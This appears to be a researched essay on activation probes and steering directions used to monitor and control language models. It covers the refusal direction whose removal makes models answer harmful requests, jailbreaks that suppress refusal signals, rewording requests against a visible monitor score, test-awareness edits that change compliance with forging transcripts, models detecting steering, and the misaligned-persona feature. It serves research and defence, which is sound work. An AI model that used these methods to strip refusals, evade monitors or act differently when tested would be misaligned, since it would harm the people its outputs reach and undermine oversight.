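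Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack did this for all eight. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break. It is only weak evidence that the system is harder to break than the others, because the same number of attempts at the earlier version's rate would have produced between three and four serious vulnerabilities, so finding one could be luck. The questions, the red-teamers' rewards and the model under attack also changed between systems.

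### Learning keywords instead of intent

Windows and running averages make a probe sensitive to the most suspicious part of a text. This helps it find a short attack, but also lets a few alarming words decide the result. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". Reassuring words can wrongly lower a probe's score. The same probe scored a message about a signal jammer low because it gave more weight to the words "research" and "purposes".

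A probe that relies on such words has learned a shortcut, a pattern that usually predicts the label in training but isn't what the label means. He and colleagues, whose probe looks for evidence in several stretches of a conversation, blame shortcuts partly on the pooling method. They kept Cunningham and colleagues' 16-token averages but trained their probe on the mean of the $K$ highest instead of letting one dominate:

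$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t$$

Suppose a lecture on toxins has four separate stretches that score 5, −2, −2 and −2, and a request for a weapon has four that score 3, 3, 3 and −1. Taking the maximum rates the lecture as more dangerous, at 5 against 3. Taking the mean of the top three scores reverses the order, with 0.33 for the lecture and 3 for the request.

He and colleagues also penalized the probe for giving uneven scores to the most suspicious stretches of a harmless training conversation, which discourages isolated peaks. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made the probe worse, because evidence of harm can be scattered across a conversation.

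The method requires less evidence than the example suggests. In the experiments, $K$ was 8 and a new 16-token window began at every token. Eight consecutive windows share nine tokens, so one technical phrase can raise the scores of all eight. This may partly explain why the probe still has trouble with long professional discussions. The overlap could help find a one-sentence request in a very long input, but the weapons-related exchanges in these tests averaged only about 3,000 tokens.

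On chemical weapons, the researchers measured a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. Changing the pooling raised this score by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points in three models, and the penalty added another 0.5 to 0.7. For Llama 3.1, the combined gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. Reading the MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, which most earlier probes used, made a larger difference, raising the score by 6.6 to 12 points. On biological weapons, attention outputs worked best for two of the three models.

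He and colleagues also tested their probe on the high-stakes datasets that McKenzie and colleagues had used. It did slightly worse than the best older method, and for Llama 3.1 a fine-tuned language model beat it 74.0% to 66.5%. The texts in these datasets average about 300 tokens, which gives the probe less evidence to accumulate.

### Asking a question before reading the answer

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, a study from OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) gave GPT-4o a passage followed by a question, such as whether the passage contains violence. They trained a linear probe on the activation of the last token, just before the model would answer yes or no. They call this prompted probing. The "did you lie?" probes for deception work similarly. An ordinary probe, by contrast, has to detect whatever trace of a property the model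 happens to leave while it does something else.

The question leads the model to gather the relevant information in one place. Tillman and Mossing compared prompted probes with ordinary ones on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes performed better, especially with few training examples. They also tended to work well on other languages after being trained on English. With enough training data, both kinds of probe could outperform asking the model and comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The advantage was largest for wrong factual answers, where the activations evidently contained information about errors that the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect.

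McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes beat a prompted 70-billion-parameter model only after training on examples from the same sources as the test collections. They suggest that their results differ from Tillman and Mossing's because Tillman and Mossing trained and tested on more similar data and put less work into the prompts for their comparison model.

Prompted probing loses most of the efficiency that makes probes attractive, because the model has to process the conversation again in a new format. The amount of extra processing depends on where the question is placed. Suppose a system checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of content, using a 40-token question for each. If each question comes before the conversation, the model must process about 10,400 tokens. If the questions come afterwards, it can process the conversation once and then each question separately, for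 a total of about 1,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that placing the questions afterwards worked almost as well.

When extra computation is impractical, they recommend probes on sparse-autoencoder features, using each feature's highest value in the passage. These did better than ordinary probes on most of the tasks but adapted poorly to other languages. A developer with plenty of labelled data may need neither method. The researchers report, without figures, that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best probes on harassment and violence.

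Unlike an ordinary probe, the question also reveals to the model what the monitor is meant to detect. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model inclined to protect its own unsafe outputs could recognise the question and respond to it.

### Requests and exchanges, not operations

These probes mostly classify requests or exchanges rather than what the model is doing. The Gemini probes read the prompt before the model has written anything, so they can detect a request for an attack but not whether Gemini will help with it. A high-stakes label describes the situation, so it would be the same whether the model gave good advice, bad advice or no answer. Anthropic's probe comes closer to identifying what the model is doing because it reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. But its training labels mark exchanges that contain harmful content, and a classifier can learn to recognise such content without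 distinguishing whether the model is supplying or quoting it.

This limitation is often acceptable for preventing misuse, because a request for a weapon justifies intervening whatever the model was going to do. It matters more when the model misbehaves on an innocent request, as when an agent breaks out of its test environment during a routine task. OpenAI monitors its agents for such behaviour in four layers. NDTV Profit reported in October 2026 that the first layer uses activation probes and passes suspicious activity, plus a random 5% of the rest, to a reviewing model. Reinforcement learning runs on OpenAI's most advanced models and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. According to Diario TI, the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

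## The refusal direction: one direction that can restrain or manipulate a model

The production probes for Gemini and Claude only read activations. Conditional activation steering also changes them by adding a refusal vector when it detects a harmful prompt, and anyone able to add that vector could instead subtract it to reduce refusals.

Formality is a harmless example. A bank can make its assistant sound more formal by adding the direction that leads from casual messages to formal letters, and a games company can make its assistant more casual by subtracting the same direction. If the bank publishes the direction, it can't prevent others from subtracting it.

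If a stranger can manipulate a direction inside a model, it matters much more when that direction controls whether the model refuses to help with a crime than when it controls how formal the model sounds.

### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Someone who knows the direction can therefore use it to strengthen a model's refusals or remove them.

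The effect of removing the direction shows that the models rely on it, and suggests that safety training left refusal dependent on something fairly simple. Arditi and colleagues caution that the finding may not hold for proprietary models, and they do not settle what the direction represents. It could be the harm in a request, the decision to decline, or just the usual wording of an apology.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

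Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the first two possibilities in three Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and again a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. The informative cases were harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those after the markers grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

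The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, which means they were nearly at right angles. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show whether the directions did different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question. After a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but the model generally kept answering "No" when they added the refusal direction. If both directions had represented harm, adding either one should have produced "Certainly". The refusal direction may simply make negative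 replies more likely, which fits the researchers' view that it mostly carries surface signals of refusal.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals agrees with what Han and colleagues inferred when they designed SafeSwitch, and it helps explain some jailbreaks, which an attacker can carry out with text alone. Certain jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the models complied with requests they still represented as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that a jailbreak can also suppress safety features, which monitors will then miss if they look only at the features active on a prompt.

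Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads harmfulness instead of refusal. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, on prompts that had got past the models' refusals. Latent Guard caught 42–75% of the persuasive prompts, depending on the model, while Llama Guard caught 0–18%. But on jailbreak templates used against Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 53.5% and Llama Guard caught 91.4%.

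The detector also kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful examples. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness signal hardly changed. A gate that reads this signal could therefore keep working after an attack that removes the model's own refusals. Zhao and colleagues claim this robustness only for the narrow fine-tuning they tested, and someone who controls the software could still disconnect the gate.

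### Many directions, one effect

Models refuse for many reasons besides danger. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

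Adding any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model declined, for example by citing a policy or asking for the missing information.

Removing directions revealed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that these refusals depend partly on other components, although they also found a broader direction whose removal suppressed most kinds of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. A developer who protected one direction would therefore leave many others unprotected.

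*What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, April 2026) offers a possible reason why different directions act alike. The study traced how a refusal vector changes the output of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An attention head weights the earlier tokens and carries information from them. The researchers steered the models while holding either the attention weights or the carried information at their unsteered values.

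Holding the attention heads' weights on tokens fixed reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average. Holding the information the heads pass on fixed reduced it by 64%, and blocking the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by about 45%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. So the vector affects the heads mostly by changing the information they pass on, rather than how they weight tokens.

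About a tenth of the connections in the layers from the steering point onwards were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared vectors found by three methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections. The same may be true of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions, though Cheng and colleagues compared methods of finding a vector, not kinds of refusal.

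The researchers could also set 85–96% of a vector's numbers to zero without eliminating the effect. Developers could use such results to decide which parts of a model to protect, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also use them to make smaller, more precise changes.

### The necessity check

Researchers often accept a direction after showing only that it detects a behaviour and that adding it changes the behaviour. In 2026, an independent researcher argued that this isn't enough and proposed a necessity check, which removes the direction to see whether the behaviour stops or becomes rarer. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using the direction. The refusal direction had already passed this kind of test by 2024.

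The formality example shows how a direction can pass the usual tests and fail this one. Suppose only the first number in an activation affects the model's tone, and the second tracks the length of the text. The formal examples happened to be long, so their activations average (3, 7), while those of the casual examples average (1, 1). The direction from casual to formal is then (2, 6), which mostly reflects length.

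Suppose a short formal sentence has activation (3, 1), where the first number controls tone. Subtracting the whole direction gives (1, −5), which lowers the first number to the casual average, so steering appears to work. Removing only the component along the direction gives (2.4, −0.8). The detector's score falls from 12 to 0, which indicates no formality, but the first number falls only from 3 to 2.4, so the sentence would probably stay formal.

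The researcher found this pattern in real models, using refusal and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) as the test behaviours. In Llama 3, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal reduced refusals. In Gemma 2, removing it increased refusals by 3 percentage points, while removing a direction corrected for variation unrelated to refusal reduced them by 17 points. The better method also depended on the behaviour. For sycophancy in Llama 3, the plain difference of means passed the check, but a trained probe failed it.

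The proposed procedure chooses between the plain and the corrected direction, removes the chosen one, and raises an alarm if the behaviour doesn't change by more than chance would explain. In 22 test cases from four model families, it found all 17 directions whose removal had the expected effect and raised an alarm in the other five. The researcher set the rule for choosing a direction on the same 22 cases, so this result is weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be. The sample is also small and covers only two behaviours.

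A failed check doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. A passed check can also mislead if the removal damages the model more generally, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing other directions. Still, the check is the right test for a gate that is supposed to suppress a behaviour. *Before the Last Token* (2026), a study of why safety probes fail, uses its own directions to describe where a probe is sensitive and doesn't treat them as controls, which is suitably cautious.

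### Read access and write access

How dangerous a direction is depends on what the person who has it can do to the model. Someone with read access can observe activations, and someone with write access can change the activations or the weights. The developer of a hosted model has both kinds of access, as does anyone who downloads an open model. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot have neither, and an outside auditor might have only read access.

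| Direction | With read access | With write access |
|---|---|---|
| Merely correlated with the behaviour | Can raise an alarm while the correlation lasts | Forceful steering may work, but removal does little |
| Causes the behaviour | Can raise an alarm | Can strengthen or suppress the behaviour |

A causal direction is more useful than a correlated one to both a developer building a gate inside the model and an attacker, because changing it changes the model's behavior. Passing the necessity check therefore doesn't show that a direction is safe. If anything, it is a reason to think harder about who will have write access to the model's weights or activations.

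Read access is also risky, because an attacker who can see a monitor's score can keep rewording a request until the score falls, without directly changing any activations.

### The "misaligned persona" and other traits

Directions can also affect a model's general character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly elsewhere. For example, after OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

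The researchers looked for the cause by comparing the activity of sparse-autoencoder features before and after the training, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* calls model diffing. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so OpenAI named it the "misaligned persona" feature.

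Adding the direction to the original model produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the badly trained models reduced their misalignment, almost completely in one trained on insecure code but less in one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument" because steering strongly enough to produce misalignment sometimes also made answers incoherent or cut them short.

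The company proposes using the feature as an early warning during training, which needs only read access. Repairing the model doesn't require steering: the model trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers in the test after it was trained on 120 examples of secure code. However, in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, the feature was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an abnormal persona, so a user could probably activate it with a prompt alone.

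A feature that can push a model toward one behavior can't always push it equally well toward the opposite, which limits the argument from formality. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that had become less active in the misaligned models. Strengthening some of them made the models behave well again, but subtracting many of the best ones from the original model had only limited success in making it misbehave. A developer might prefer to build a safeguard on such a feature, because an attacker could do less with it than with the refusal direction.

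Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a general way to monitor and control character traits. Cheng and colleagues cite these vectors among methods for reducing invented statements. Reversing the same vector might increase invented statements, but given OpenAI's result, researchers need to test the effect of reversal for each trait.

### Changing whether a model recognises a test

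Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning about being tested from reasoning about the task. They used it to edit the weights of three open models with 32 billion parameters so that the models reasoned about being tested more or less often.

The edits had a large effect on what the models wrote. Without them, QwQ's reasoning indicated that it recognised an evaluation in 17.7% of cases on prompts that asked for things like phishing emails and disinformation. The edits could lower this to 0.8% or raise it to 57.9%.

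They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks that required a tool call, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had two versions, one with a real institution and the other with an obviously fictional one. The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks.

| Model | Real institution: unedited / less awareness / more awareness | Fictional institution: unedited / less awareness / more awareness |
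|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% / 28.8% / 56.3% | 69.7% / 53.0% / 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% / 41.8% / 22.2% | 37.5% / 68.0% / 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% / 9.4% / 27.5% | 20.8% / 15.4% / 40.2% |

Reducing test awareness more than doubled Qwen3's compliance on the real versions, but lowered compliance in the other two models. Increasing test awareness raised compliance in all three, though only slightly in Qwen3. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that reasoning about tests had made Qwen3 comply less, so an ordinary audit could have missed how harmful the model can be.

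That is plausible but not certain, because the edits also changed how often the models identified a scenario as fictional. A model that treats a university as invented may forge its transcripts because doing so would harm no one, whether or not it also treats the request as a test. The researchers saw no significant change in compliance with requests for harmful text alone, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of judging long, partial answers.

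An evaluator could use this direction to look for hidden bad behaviour, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could use the same edit to make Qwen3 more compliant. Anthropic ran a related test on its own models by suppressing their internal representations of being tested. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic described it as modest.

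Such tests assume that the model can't tell when someone is steering it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) showed that models can be trained to tell. The paper fine-tuned seven open models to report when a vector for some concept, such as London, had been added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Before the training, no model detected more than 8.1%.

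The trained models' skill at noticing steering transferred to vectors that pointed in similar directions to the training ones, but almost completely failed on the rest. Noticing the steering also didn't help the models resist it. In all five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested on factual questions, the trained version gave the wrong answer it was steered towards more often than the original did, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave wrong answers. Evaluators can probably keep using steering for now, but they shouldn't assume that models will never notice it.

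### Manipulating a model and manipulating people

An evaluator who manipulates a model by suppressing its test awareness harms nobody, but a criminal who removes its refusals harms the people who receive its phishing emails. Most of the evidence concerns manipulating the model, not the harm to people that can follow. Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment measured how often models complied with requests for forged transcripts and disinformation, but nobody received the output, so it did not test whether the output would have deceived anyone.

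A company could also use steering to manipulate the people who use its model. It might steer its sales assistant towards flattery or false confidence, and a customer would have no way of knowing. An auditor who read the company's written instructions to the model would find nothing suspicious, because the manipulation would be in the activations. With read access to the activations, the auditor could compare them with those of an unsteered copy of the model run on the same conversation.

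This risk is still mostly hypothetical. A dishonest company would probably get better results from a simple instruction or from fine-tuning, which worked more reliably than steering in Chang and colleagues' persuasion experiment. In all these cases the harm comes through the model's output, so checks on that output remain useful however the model was manipulated.

### Should researchers publish directions?

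Researchers who publish such work mostly argue that it adds little to what attackers can already do. Arditi and colleagues accept that their finding makes open models' safeguards somewhat easier to bypass, but point out that people could already do this by fine-tuning. They also think it is important for policy that people know how fragile these safeguards are. Cheng and colleagues note that adversarial prompts can already defeat refusals without access to the weights, and expect a better understanding of steering to lead to better defences. Abdelnabi and Salem, who released their code and data, argue that test awareness already distorts safety results and that exposing it makes models safer overall.

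The best reply is that a new method can make an already possible attack easier. If the method is cheap and reliable, people who lack the skill for the older ones can use it. Editing the model also affects its response to every prompt, whereas an adversarial prompt may work on one request and fail on the next. The defensive benefit is less certain than the researchers suggest, because many directions can control refusal and a defender has to protect all of them against an attacker who needs only one.

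Publishing the finding but withholding the vectors, the code and any edited models would be more cautious. However, the general finding may be enough for a skilled person with an open model to reproduce them, in which case withholding them would mainly hinder everyone else. It would also prevent useful checks, such as the one by Cooney and colleagues, who needed the released code for the Goldowsky-Dill deception probe to find its apparent error.

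Publishing detectors while withholding ready-made edits doesn't work as a compromise for a causal direction, because the vector that detects the behaviour can be the same one that controls it. The compromise seems reasonable for directions that are only correlated with the behaviour.

### Open and hosted weights

A published direction gives control only to someone with write access to the model, so releasing a model's weights matters more than releasing any one direction. The case for open weights is that outsiders can study the model without the developer's permission. Arditi, Zhao, Joad and Cheng and their colleagues all worked on open models. Independent researchers could hardly have discovered how easily refusal can be removed if every model had been available only through a hosted service.

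However, a developer can't take open weights back. If someone finds a way to remove a safeguard, the developer can release a better version, but the old copies remain in use. Supporters of open weights can answer that developers should therefore judge a model before release by what it could do without its refusals. This rule is sound, and it becomes more restrictive as models become more capable.

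When a company hosts a model, it keeps write access to itself and can replace a gate as soon as the gate fails. Users can still shift activations through text, as jailbreaks do, but they can't subtract a vector from them. But hosting also concentrates the power to manipulate the model. The company can steer it without telling anyone, and outsiders depend on the company's own account of what it found inside. For example, Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders can't repeat that work without access to the model's internals.

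Companies could answer this objection by giving independent auditors supervised access. Auditors could read activations and run steering experiments on the company's own computers, without being able to copy the weights. They would also need a way to confirm that they were examining the model the public uses, since a company could otherwise show them an unsteered version.
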